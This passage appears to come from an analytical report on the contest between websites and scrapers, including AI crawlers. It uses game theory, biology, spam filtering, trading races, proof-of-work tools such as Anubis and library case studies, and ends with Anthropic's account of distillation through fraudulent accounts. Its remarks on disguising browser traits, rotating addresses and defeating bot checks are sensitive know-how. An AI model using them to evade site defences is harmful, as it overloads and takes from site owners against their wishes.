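| Strategies cycle | change, and old ones return | roughly steady | swings around an average |
| Spending climbs without changing the balance | change, and old ones rarely return | rises | roughly steady |

If one side gives up, or both stop escalating, the contest has reached an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The scrapers' success rate is often not enough to tell which outcome a site is in. If half of all disguised scrapers get in year after year, the two sides may have reached a truce, the rate may be the average of a cycle, or both sides may have doubled their budgets in a race that left the rate unchanged.

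### A game with two signals

Suppose that a defender can check only one of two signals on each visit, browser traits or behaviour, and that a collector can convincingly imitate a person on only one of them. If the defender checks the signal that the collector has imitated, the collector gets in and takes something worth 1, which the site loses. Otherwise the defender blocks the visit and the collector gets nothing. The table gives the collector's gain:

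| | Defender checks browser traits | Defender checks behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Collector imitates browser traits | 1 | 0 |
| Collector imitates behaviour | 0 | 1 |

Game theorists call this game Matching Pennies, after a version in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match. It is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain equals the other's loss.

No cell of the table is stable. If the defender always checks browser traits, the collector will imitate those. The defender then does better by checking behaviour, the collector switches to imitating behaviour, and the defender goes back to browser traits. Unlike a company in the earlier robots.txt example, which had a best choice whatever its rival did, each side here has a best choice that depends on what the other is doing.

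The game does have an equilibrium if both sides choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the collector imitates browser traits and *q* the probability that the defender checks them. The collector gets in with probability:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The collector does best by always imitating browser traits if *q* is above one half, and by always imitating behaviour if *q* is below one half. The two disguises work equally well only when *q* = ½. The same reasoning for the defender gives *p* = ½. At this equilibrium, the collector gets in on half of its visits.

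### What happens when both sides learn

Site owners and scraper operators do not work out an equilibrium in advance. They adjust to what has recently worked. Economists and computer scientists model this with learning rules, and a standard one is multiplicative weights. After every round, each side raises the odds of the option that would have done better against the other side's latest strategy. With a step size of 1, the rule for this game is:

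new odds of imitating browser traits = old odds × e^(2*q* − 1)

new odds of checking browser traits = old odds × e^(1 − 2*p*)

Here the odds are the probability of an option divided by the probability of the alternative. If the collector starts with a slight preference for imitating browser traits, the rule produces this:

| Round | Collector imitates browser traits | Defender checks browser traits |
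|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |
| 7 | 30% | 51% |
| 11 | 57% | 78% |
| 14 | 84% | 53% |

By round 14 the two sides had gone once around the equilibrium and were further from it than when they started. This movement is hard to see in the averages. From round 0 to round 13, the collector imitated browser traits 50% of the time, the defender checked them 55% of the time, and the collector got in on 51% of its visits. Its success rate in individual rounds ranged from 44% to 60%.

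Smaller steps slow the outward drift. If both sides adjust continuously, it disappears and they circle the equilibrium instead. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved this for a broad family of learning rules. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. In the two-signal game, one can see why from a quantity that the continuous version of multiplicative weights never changes:

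*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)

This product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so a path that starts away from the equilibrium cannot reach it, however long the two sides keep learning.

Real contestants change their software in steps, so the drift away from equilibrium matters more than the perfect circle around it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that step-by-step learning moves the two sides away from such an equilibrium and towards the extremes, where a side nearly always makes the same choice. They found the same result when the sides learned at different speeds, took smaller steps over time, or used other learning rules from the same family.

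In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), the same researchers worked out the path in detail for two-by-two games and a related rule called gradient descent. They proved that after some point at least one side is always committed to a single option. Each trip around the equilibrium is wider and takes longer than the last, but the averages over time still converge to the equilibrium. In a contest like this, a defender who looked only at long-run averages would see an even mix of disguises, but in the daily logs, one disguise would dominate for a while and then give way to the other.

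Some learning rules do settle. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, studied an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which counts the latest round's result twice and subtracts the result before it. Each side in effect assumes that the latest trend will continue, which damps the swings enough for play to reach the equilibrium.

Settling may take a very long time, however. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) found that the speed depends on the smallest probability in the equilibrium, δ. Their guaranteed rate of convergence contains the factor e^(−1/δ), which is about 3,000 times smaller when δ is 0.1 than when it is 0.5. They also proved that no better guarantee is possible in general. Learning is therefore slowest when the equilibrium includes an option that a side should rarely use, such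 as an expensive check that a site should run on one visit in fifty.

All these rules assume that both sides find out how the option they did not choose would have performed. A site lacks this information because it cannot count the scrapers that fooled it. The real contest is also not zero-sum, since a site that blocks a customer by mistake loses a sale without any scraper gaining. The theorems therefore don't imply that web scraping will cycle, but they do undermine the idea that two sides that keep learning from each other must eventually settle down.

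### When changing costs money

The game so far leaves out the cost of changing tactics. In practice, a defender has to write and test new rules, and *Repeated Games with Switching Costs* (Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva, 2021) also mentions server downtime and staff wages. The paper analyses repeated zero-sum games in which only one side pays each time it changes its choice.

Suppose the defender in the two-signal game pays *c* whenever it checks a different signal from the one it checked last time. Let *r* be the probability that it repeats its last choice. If *r* is at least one half, the collector does best by betting on a repeat, and the defender's average loss per round is:

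loss = *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

The first term is the probability that the collector gets in, and the other is the average cost of changing. If *c* is below 1, the loss is smallest when *r* is one half, so the defender should keep choosing at random as if changes were free. It then loses (1 + *c*)/2 per round. If *c* is above 1, the loss is smallest when *r* is 1. The defender never changes, the collector learns which signal to imitate, and it gets in every time. (A defender that changes more than half the time does no better, because the collector can bet on a change instead.)

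One side therefore gives up and play stops when a change costs more than 1, the full value of what the collector takes in a round. Tsodikovich and colleagues proved that in every two-by-two game, the side that pays for changes should either use the same random mix as before or never change at all. If only the collector pays, the roles reverse, and above the cut-off it keeps one disguise and never gets in.

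Games with more options can have a middle stage. Tsodikovich and colleagues analyzed rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and one side bears the same cost each time it changes its choice. If the cost is below 1, that side should mix all three options evenly, and if it is above 2, that side should never change. Between 1 and 2, it should repeat its last choice two thirds of the time and otherwise move to the next option in a fixed order. Cycling is the best available strategy in that range, so it doesn't show that a player has failed to learn.

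The best strategy also stays the same across a range of costs and changes only at certain thresholds. If a defender makes disguises slightly more expensive to change, scrapers may therefore behave as before, even if the extra cost reduces their profit.

A "round" in this model is best read as the time the other side needs to respond. If a new disguise works for a month, its cost should be compared with the value of all the pages collected that month, not the value of a single visit. Faster responses by the defender would reduce that value and bring the collector closer to stopping.

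### Running to stay in place

In the two-signal game, neither side ever gets better at imitating or checking. Biologists have a theory of contests in which both sides improve without getting ahead. Leigh Van Valen proposed it in 1973 to explain why older groups of species in the fossil record seemed no less likely to die out than younger ones. Much of a species' environment consists of other species, which keep evolving too. Van Valen named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

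The hypothesis explains how a steady success rate can hide large changes on both sides. Testing one side's current version against an older version of the other can reveal them. Current AI models easily read the distorted text that sites used in 2010, and the moving-dot puzzles of 2026 would almost certainly have defeated 2010 software. Both sides have therefore improved, although sites still can't reliably keep software out.

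An arms race can also favour one side. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), argued that a species under strong selection may evolve faster than an opponent under weak selection. They called this the life-dinner principle, after a remark based on one of Aesop's fables that the rabbit outruns the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner (quoted from their paper in Wiktionary, *life-dinner principle*). The rabbit is under stronger selection because losing the race ends its chance to reproduce, while a fox that loses can still catch another rabbit.

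On the web, either side may have more at stake. A news publisher may depend on readers who now get their answers from a chatbot, while an AI company loses little without that one publisher's articles. But a company whose business is selling scraped prices may have to close if it cannot scrape a large shop's site, while the shop loses little when a rival sees its prices. The life-dinner principle would predict more effort from the publisher in the first case and from the scraping company in the second.

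Biologists also recognise an opposing effect, the rare-enemy principle. A species that seldom meets a particular enemy is under little pressure to evolve a defence against it. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, describe a tug of war between this principle and the life-dinner principle. A small website may likewise see a given scraper too seldom to learn to recognise it.

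The comparison with evolution fails because sites, unlike prey animals, can buy and share defences. A small site can use the same bot management as a large one, and the vendor may have seen the scraper on thousands of other sites. Scraper operators can also buy help. However much a side has at stake, it needs money to act, and many publishers have little.

### Programs that evolved against each other

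Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI studied a Red Queen contest between programs in *Digital Red Queen* (2026). They used Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write small programs called warriors, which share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. The last warrior still running wins.

The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and the simulator tested them. In each round, the researchers kept the warrior that did best against the winners of earlier rounds, then had the model develop another to beat that one as well. They ran this 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior.

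For comparison, the researchers also had the model develop warriors against one fixed opponent. They did this for each of 294 human-written warriors, and the resulting collection could beat or tie 96.3% of them. But the new warriors were specialists, and a single one could beat or tie only 27.9% of the human-written warriors on average. When the opponents kept changing, the new warriors became better all-rounders from round to round in tests against human-written warriors that had played no part in their development.

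Warriors from separate runs also began to behave alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written opponents, and these profiles grew more similar over time, although the programs' code did not. The model had written many different programs that performed in much the same way, as separate groups of animals have evolved eyes by different routes.

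This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. The trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The design also explains some of the slowdown within each run, because each new winner joined a growing group of old ones and so changed the task less than the previous winner had.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of these three-warrior cycles when each new warrior had to face up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one. A defender may likewise benefit from keeping old checks. If a site drops them whenever it adds a new one, old disguises can work again, but every check it keeps will go on producing false positives.

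The warriors' convergence does not mean that scrapers and defences will settle on one design. The warriors all had the same goal, fought under the same fixed rules and faced no penalty for changing, and older warriors never adapted to newer ones. Websites and scrapers have different goals, both sides keep adapting, and a new browser or AI model can change the rules.

### How spam became bearable

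Email shows that a contest can become tolerable without ending. In the early 2000s, many people feared that spam would make email useless. By most estimates, spam still accounts for nearly half of all messages, but people who use a large mail service see little of it. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, though the company can count only the spam that its filters or users recognise.

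When an email arrives, the receiving server checks whether the sender's stated domain has authorised the sending server, and whether the message has a valid cryptographic signature from that domain. These checks help establish who sent the message, but a spammer can authenticate a domain as easily as anyone else. The server therefore also considers the domain's reputation, which depends partly on how often recipients have marked its messages as spam. A filter examines the content, and doubtful messages go to a spam folder. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their messages and keep their complaint rate below 0.3%.

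Spammers keep sending spam because another million messages cost them almost nothing and a handful of replies can cover the expense. Mail providers also keep spending money to block it. The amount of spam that reaches people, however, has settled. The drawback is that a few large providers now largely decide whose mail arrives, and people who run their own mail servers often have trouble reaching Gmail users.

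Websites have copied much of this system. They score visitors, keep lists of verified crawlers and share reputation data through companies such as Cloudflare. But several features that made spam manageable are missing:

- A mail server can take its time and put a doubtful message in a folder, where the recipient can still find it. A website has to answer within a second or so, and a person it turns away may not come back.
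- Recipients tell the provider when its filter has made a mistake. Nobody tells a site that one of yesterday's readers was a scraper.
- Spam works only if a person reads it, so a filter can still defeat it after delivery. A scraper has what it wants as soon as the page arrives.

Honest bulk senders also have a strong reason to identify themselves, since authenticated mail is more likely to arrive. An AI crawler that identifies itself may get in less often than one that does not, because many sites block AI crawlers by name. The comparison with email therefore works best for visitors that sites want to admit, such as search crawlers.

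### How trading got faster

In financial markets, traders competed by becoming ever faster. When the price of a stock-index future rises in Chicago, a fund in New York that follows the same index is briefly too cheap. The first trader to buy it at the old price makes an almost certain profit. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long these opportunities lasted. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed.

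Traders had spent heavily to become that fast. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private project from 2010, a $300 million cable between Chicago and the New York area that shortened the round trip by about three milliseconds. The spending did not use up the opportunities, because they arise whenever prices move and somebody always comes first. If every trader becomes twice as fast, they still finish in the same order.

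Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. To measure the total value of such races, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's record of every message between traders and the exchange (*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, 2021). Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade, so they show who won but not whether anyone else was racing. The record covered 43 trading days in late 2015 and, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, contained 2.2 billion messages.

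| Measure | Result for large London stocks |
|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537 |
| Most common winning margin | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume | 22% |
| Average prize | about £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

Each prize is tiny, but together they add up to roughly £1,000 per stock per day. Aquilina and colleagues estimated a total of about $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide, though they extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange. Other investors pay for the races. Anyone who offers to trade at a stated price risks a loss if a faster firm reacts to news first, so they ask for a better price to compensate. The researchers calculated that ending the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17%.

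Budish and colleagues proposed ending the speed races between trading firms by changing the market's rules. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together in an auction, so that a lead of a few millionths of a second would rarely matter. Without such a change, a firm that stopped investing in speed would lose its share of the prizes.

Bots that buy tickets and scarce retail stock come closest to this pattern on the web. They also race one another for goods that only one buyer can have, and a shop could replace the race with a lottery. In contrast, any number of AI companies can copy the same article, so they gain nothing by arriving a millisecond earlier. Scrapers also have to get past a defender, whereas an exchange doesn't try to keep fast traders out. The exchange could also count every winner and loser, which no website can do.

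### Which pattern fits web access?

Most websites hardly resist scraping. Most of the popular sites in DataDome's survey let in every test bot. Some owners may not know that software is copying their pages, but many probably lose too little to pay for a defence. They tolerate this level of scraping without having negotiated it, but that could change if scraping put more load on their servers or drew away more of their readers.

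A settlement like the one in email is most likely for declared crawlers, since most large training crawlers already obey robots.txt. There is no such settlement for live fetchers, because companies still disagree about whether robots.txt applies to them.

When disguised scrapers target sites with valuable content, the most likely pattern is that both sides spend more while the balance between them changes little. The best long-run evidence is the price of paid CAPTCHA solving, which has hardly changed even though sites moved from distorted text to picture grids and background scores after 2010. The profit on each trading opportunity has also hardly changed.

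This evidence has gaps. The price covers only the puzzle, not the other checks a scraper may face, and the solving services in Ousat and colleagues' study did much worse against the score-only version of reCAPTCHA. Nobody publishes what both sides spend in total, so outsiders cannot tell whether defenders of well-protected sites have gained or lost ground.

There is less evidence that these contests cycle. In the two-signal game, a collector that learns to imitate one signal stops imitating the other, so a check the defender had abandoned becomes useful again. On the web, however, collectors usually keep their old skills as they learn new ones. For example, distorted text did not become a good test again after sites stopped using it, because software can still read it. A collector that can imitate both signals at once always gets in, and the defender must then find a third. This produces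 a succession of new tests, which resembles the history of CAPTCHAs.

Cycles could still appear where a side cannot do everything at once. Each added check slows a site and may block more customers, so defenders have a reason to drop checks that no longer catch much. Disguises are limited too, as Fayolle and colleagues found that altering some browser traits often made an agent easier to detect. Researchers could look for cycles by keeping copies of old scrapers and running them every year against their own test sites with current defences. A scraper that stopped working and later began to get in again would be evidence of a cycle.

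## Whom does the contest favour?

A collector will keep sending software to a site for as long as the visits pay. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *v* the value of what the software brings back, and *c* the cost of an attempt. The collector continues while:

*p* × *v* > *c*

In other words, *v* must exceed *c*/*p*, the average cost of one success. A defence that halves the chance of success therefore hurts the collector as much as one that doubles the cost of each attempt.

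### Cheap collection stops first

TollBit examined nearly 40 sellers of scraping services and found that advanced ones charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents a page. The table compares this price with the cost of a simple crawl and with a price ten times as high. Apart from the 2.25 cents, all the starting figures are invented:

| Target | Value | Chance of success | Expected gain per attempt | Cost 0.01¢ | Cost 2.25¢ | Cost 22.5¢ |
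|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page of ordinary text for training | 0.1¢ | 90% | 0.09¢ | continue | stop | stop |
| News article for a chatbot's answer | 3¢ | 90% | 2.7¢ | continue | continue | stop |
| Rival's price for a popular product | 50¢ | 90% | 45¢ | continue | continue | continue |
| Concert ticket for resale | $40 | 5% | $2 | continue | continue | continue |

As costs rise, bulk collection of ordinary text stops first and the ticket bot stops last, even though it fails 19 times out of 20. Making collection more expensive may therefore sharply reduce a site's automated traffic without stopping the bots that do the most harm.

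According to TollBit, AI developers combine several methods and move to more sophisticated ones where they meet resistance, as the rule predicts. Few could afford to use the most expensive services everywhere. At the top price, the 3.75 billion requests that DataDome counted from Meta's indexing crawler in one quarter would have cost $84 million. TollBit estimates that collecting data for a consumer AI product probably costs tens of millions of dollars a year, though it has a commercial reason to make scraping look expensive.

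The rule leaves out the cost of preparation. A collector that meets a new kind of check has to adapt its software once, at a cost *F*, and can then use the result on all *N* pages behind that check. Adapting is worthwhile if:

*N* × (*pv* − *c*) > *F*

An unusual check on one small site may work for years because *N* is too small to justify the effort of defeating it, but it can fail soon after thousands of sites adopt it. Defeating background scoring also mostly takes this kind of effort, because an agent can reuse the signs of trust that Ousat and colleagues studied.

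### Charging visitors in computing time

Proof-of-work is the most direct attempt to raise *c*. The site sends a short text, and the visitor's computer must find a number to combine with it so that a standard scrambling function turns the combination into a result starting with enough zeros. The computer can only try one number after another, but the site can check the answer with a single calculation. Each additional binary zero required doubles the average number of tries.

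In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed deterring spam by making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. A computer for sending spam cost about a dollar a day at the time, including electricity and the connection. Spammers charged roughly 0.005 cents per message, so each machine had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit it to that number.

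But advertisers could afford to pay more. About 0.003% of recipients bought something, so even at 0.1 cents per message, a price spammers had charged in the past, a profit of $33.33 per sale would cover the advertising. To make spam unprofitable at that price, the puzzle had to take 43 seconds, which limits a machine to 2,000 messages a day.

This limit was about 33 times the 60 or so legitimate messages that the average computer sent each day, but spammers would buy fast machines. Even with puzzles designed to run at similar speeds on all computers, the fastest were four times as quick as the slowest, which reduced the margin from 33 times to about 8. Laurie and Clayton also considered spammers who hijacked a million computers instead of buying them. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would then require a limit of 250 messages a day per machine, only about four times the average.

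Many honest senders exceed the average by more than that. In one day's records from a large British internet provider, 1.56% of customers sent more than four times the average and 0.62% sent more than eight times. Limits at those levels, applied hour by hour, would have inconvenienced 13% and 5% of customers. The puzzle would have stopped only the least profitable spam.

Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, replied that mail servers should require the work only for messages that look like spam. This spares most honest senders, but the scheme then depends on a filter, and honest senders whose messages it mistakes for spam still have to do the work.

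### Do the puzzles work against AI crawlers?

Proof-of-work became popular again in 2025 through Anubis, a free tool that many open-source projects put in front of their websites. In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, its developer, Iaso, writes that it follows the basic idea of hashcash, the best-known proof-of-work scheme for email. A browser that solves the puzzle receives a token and sends it with later requests, so it doesn't have to solve a puzzle for every page as long as it keeps the token.

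In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* what the puzzles cost a crawler. With the default settings, a token took about 65,000 calculations on average and lasted a week. The smallest server in Google's cloud could do about two million calculations per second. Ormandy estimated the number of sites using the project from the 11,508 people who had bookmarked it on GitHub, and found that six minutes of computing would give a crawler a week's access to all those sites. He put the cost at approximately $0, and pointed out that people with weak devices wait much longer.

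A reader of Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2025), which had endorsed Ormandy's argument, objected that many scrapers do not keep their tokens. They send each request from a different home internet address to avoid blocks, so they need a new token each time. If they reuse a token, the site can link their requests and limit them. Symbiote, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, reported traffic like this, with more than a million requests from over 500,000 addresses.

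Ormandy's small server would need a little over four hours to produce half a million tokens, which still costs well under a dollar. The objection therefore does little to support the idea that computing costs deter AI companies. It is more convincing about linking, because a scraper that keeps its token loses some of the anonymity that its many addresses provided.

Harder puzzles would run into Laurie and Clayton's problem. Suppose that an hour of processor time costs 2 cents and a page is worth 0.1 cents to a crawler. If every page required a new puzzle, each puzzle would have to take the crawler three minutes to cancel out the page's value. A phone a quarter as fast would need 12 minutes.

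Yet site owners report that Anubis works, at least for a while. In *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, Brucker (2025) wrote that Anubis was lowering the load on attacked servers "a lot", and predicted that crawlers would learn to solve the puzzles once enough sites used them, which they had already begun to do. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* describes how Codeberg, a Berlin-based community that hosts open-source code, slowed down badly after crawlers learned to pass a check that had kept them out.

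This is probably because Anubis mainly imposes *F*, the one-time cost of adapting. In Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, Iaso describes the calculation as a way to prove that the visitor can run a page's scripts, which simple bots cannot do until somebody programs them to. That keeps out crawlers whose operators haven't added this ability, but more operators will add it as the tool spreads. Fayolle and colleagues, citing the tool's own documentation, conclude that proof-of-work should complement stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

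### One way in, many attempts

As Liu and colleagues argued about CAPTCHAs, an attacker has to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60.

The calculation assumes that the defender learns nothing from the failures. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting the collector banned. The collector then gets in before the ban with probability:

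0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

If defenders share what they see, and this raises the chance of a ban to 45% per attempt, the collector's chance of success falls to 10%. But a ban only helps if the collector has to spend money or effort to come back under a new identity.

The outcome also depends on what the collector wants. A collector seeking one confidential document needs to succeed only once, whereas a scraper that wants an entire library catalogue must succeed hundreds of thousands of times, and the volume of requests exposes it. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the University of North Carolina's library catalogue received 15 searches combining "Finnish" and "Music" in the whole of November 2024 and 11,329 on 4 December.

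In practice, many defenders make little use of what they could see. TollBit notes that most publishers rely on one security product, while a scraper's operator can try dozens of services until one works. Small sites also tend to share information haphazardly. Casden and colleagues found that library staff often spent weeks or months on what they thought was a local fault before learning that other libraries had the same problem.

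### What if both sides spend more?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether an attacker does better or worse when both sides increase their investment in step. In one of their models, an attacker and a defender search the same software for security flaws. There are *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender *D*, neither more than *N*, the expected number of usable flaws is:

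*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the result is:

| Effort by each side | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flaws | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, leaving the attacker little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to hold the whole border. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

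They list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. An open website meets only some of them:

| Condition | Open website |
|---|---|
| A defender who fully covers a way in stops attacks there | No, if software can produce the same evidence as a person |
| With enough spending, the defender can cover every way in | Doubtful, since new browsers and AI models create more, and search engines hold copies of the pages |
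| At lower spending, the attacker finds gaps | Yes |
| The attack succeeds if any one way in works, and fails if none does | Yes |

The web therefore shares the half of the pattern that helps the attacker, but may never reach the half that helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a similar case, in which a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, 80% of interceptors hit, and every missed missile reaches the ship. Two out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. Adding interceptors at this rate never stops every missile, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. A site that stops a constant share of scrapers is in a similar position, because it loses twice as many pages when the number of attempts doubles.

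The first condition does hold for pages that a site never sends to strangers. TollBit ran commercial scrapers against 30 well-known publishers' sites, some of them paywalled, and in several cases retrieved the full text of paywalled articles. The scrapers failed completely in three cases, the only ones in which the server applied the paywall itself instead of leaving this to the reader's browser. A publisher can protect its articles this way if it is willing to stop showing them to casual readers.

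Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender gains if both sides tend to discover the same flaws. Something similar happens when scrapers share software. Zyte says defence companies have studied the free programs that disguise a browser and now counter them. A collector can avoid this by building its own browser, but Zyte says this takes a team of experts and a massive investment.

### Who gains at each size?

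The contest favours large organisations on both sides, mainly because of fixed costs. A hypothetical collector that spends $500,000 a year on a team to keep its scrapers working pays 50 cents a page for that team if it collects a million pages a year, but a twentieth of a cent a page if it collects a billion.

Large AI companies can afford to keep scraping content and to sign licensing deals with the publishers that matter most to them. They now pay more for access that TollBit describes as unreliable, but their smaller competitors face the same rise in costs with less money, so the large companies may still gain an advantage over them.

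**Start-ups** lack the engineers to collect data at scale and the agreements that would give them access. Zyte considers the barrier to entry "impossibly high for smaller players" that want to collect data at scale by themselves, and expects some major sites to admit only the AI agents of companies they have agreements with. Zyte has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to sell data to smaller firms, but the conclusion is supported by the fact that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them.

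Large platforms can build their own defences, but scrapers can still get past them. TollBit reports that Google spent tens of thousands of staff hours and millions of dollars on a system to protect its search results. A scraping company got past the system anyway, and Google sued it in December 2025. Google can absorb that loss and pay for the lawsuit, but most publishers could do neither.

**Sellers of defences and of ways around them** earn money whichever side is ahead. They develop a technique once and spread the cost over all their customers, and each improvement on one side gives the other a reason to buy an upgrade. Nobody knows how large the trade is. Ousat and colleagues quote an estimate of $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year for CAPTCHA-solving services alone.

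**Small sites** can rent the same defences as large ones, and some are free, but they often have nobody to choose and adjust them. They also pay to answer scrapers' requests, an expense that a scraper's operator ignores. If a page is worth a hundredth of a cent to the operator and sending the request costs less than that, the operator will request it even if the page costs the site a full cent to produce.

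### Libraries, archives and volunteer projects

The University of North Carolina's libraries kept an unusually full record of what this did to them. In spring 2024, software running in commercial data centres began requesting huge numbers of pages from their sites, some of it under the names of known AI crawlers. A second, more aggressive wave arrived late that year. It used an ordinary browser's name and home internet addresses, and repeatedly disrupted the public catalogue for days at a time. Casden and colleagues describe the defences they tried one after another:

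| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Banning known crawlers and their addresses | Worked on the first wave but not on the second |
| Limiting the rate of requests | Brief respites, after which the bots returned at a slower pace |
| Banning visitors who combined implausibly many search filters | Requests fell by 81% from one week to the next, and the catalogue was stable for nearly a month |
| Blocking all of China, then Brazil | Traffic moved to other countries almost at once |
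| A commercial firewall with bot filtering | Stable for nearly a month |
| The same vendor's AI-based detection | Seemed to solve the problem, but would have more than doubled the price |
| Cloudflare's Turnstile on the most demanding searches | Load returned to normal within hours, with very few outages afterwards |

The ban on excessive filters shows how useful local knowledge can be. It relied on the librarians' understanding of how people search a catalogue, which a general-purpose product would have lacked. The ban caused only one complaint in five months, and outages returned when staff removed it. But the library also needed skilled engineers, help from the university's security office and money for a firewall to keep its catalogue running. The origin of the second wave was hidden, so the main evidence for blaming AI companies is its timing.

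Three surveys from spring 2025 suggest that the problem was common. In the North Carolina team's informal survey, 65% of respondents were fighting bots or running degraded services. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a research centre that works with museums, libraries and archives, in which 74.4% of respondents were actively trying to limit bots. The figure was 75.5% among the open research repositories in Shearer and Walk's *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (2025), though that survey had only 66 responses. These shares are probably too high for the sector as a whole, because institutions with a bot problem had more reason to answer.

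The defences have also done some damage. Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories* mentions repositories that accidentally blocked scholarly indexes and directories, which help researchers find the repositories' contents. That is a serious loss for an institution whose purpose is open access, even if its servers stay up.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth people and bots used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots made 65% of the requests that used the most resources, but about 35% of page views. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to readers, where delivering them takes fewer resources, but crawlers also open the obscure pages that only its central servers hold.

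Open-source projects often depend on unpaid volunteers to run their servers. Fudzilla reports that the Fedora project's code-hosting team blocked all traffic from Brazil, and that traffic from the Chinese company Alibaba's network temporarily took some of KDE's systems offline. GNOME installed Anubis, which kept bots out but could leave people on phones waiting for up to two minutes. Volunteers and readers bore these burdens but had nothing to gain from the data.

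### When AI companies are the defenders

AI companies also sell access to models that others want to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding and using software tools.

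The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which a busy customer might make. Even at a hypothetical 10 cents each, they would have cost $1.6 million in total. Developing the same abilities independently would probably have cost far more, so rising costs stop this kind of valuable, targeted collection last.

Anthropic had advantages that few websites have. Every visitor needed an account, and the company could look for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts across long series of requests. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

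The campaigns were easier to recognise than to keep out. The companies bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Bans achieve little when accounts are this easy to replace. Anthropic did not report how long the campaigns lasted or whether its measures ended them.

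The accusation comes from Anthropic, and none of the three accused companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rival models improved. Anthropic also supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China and used the case to argue for them.

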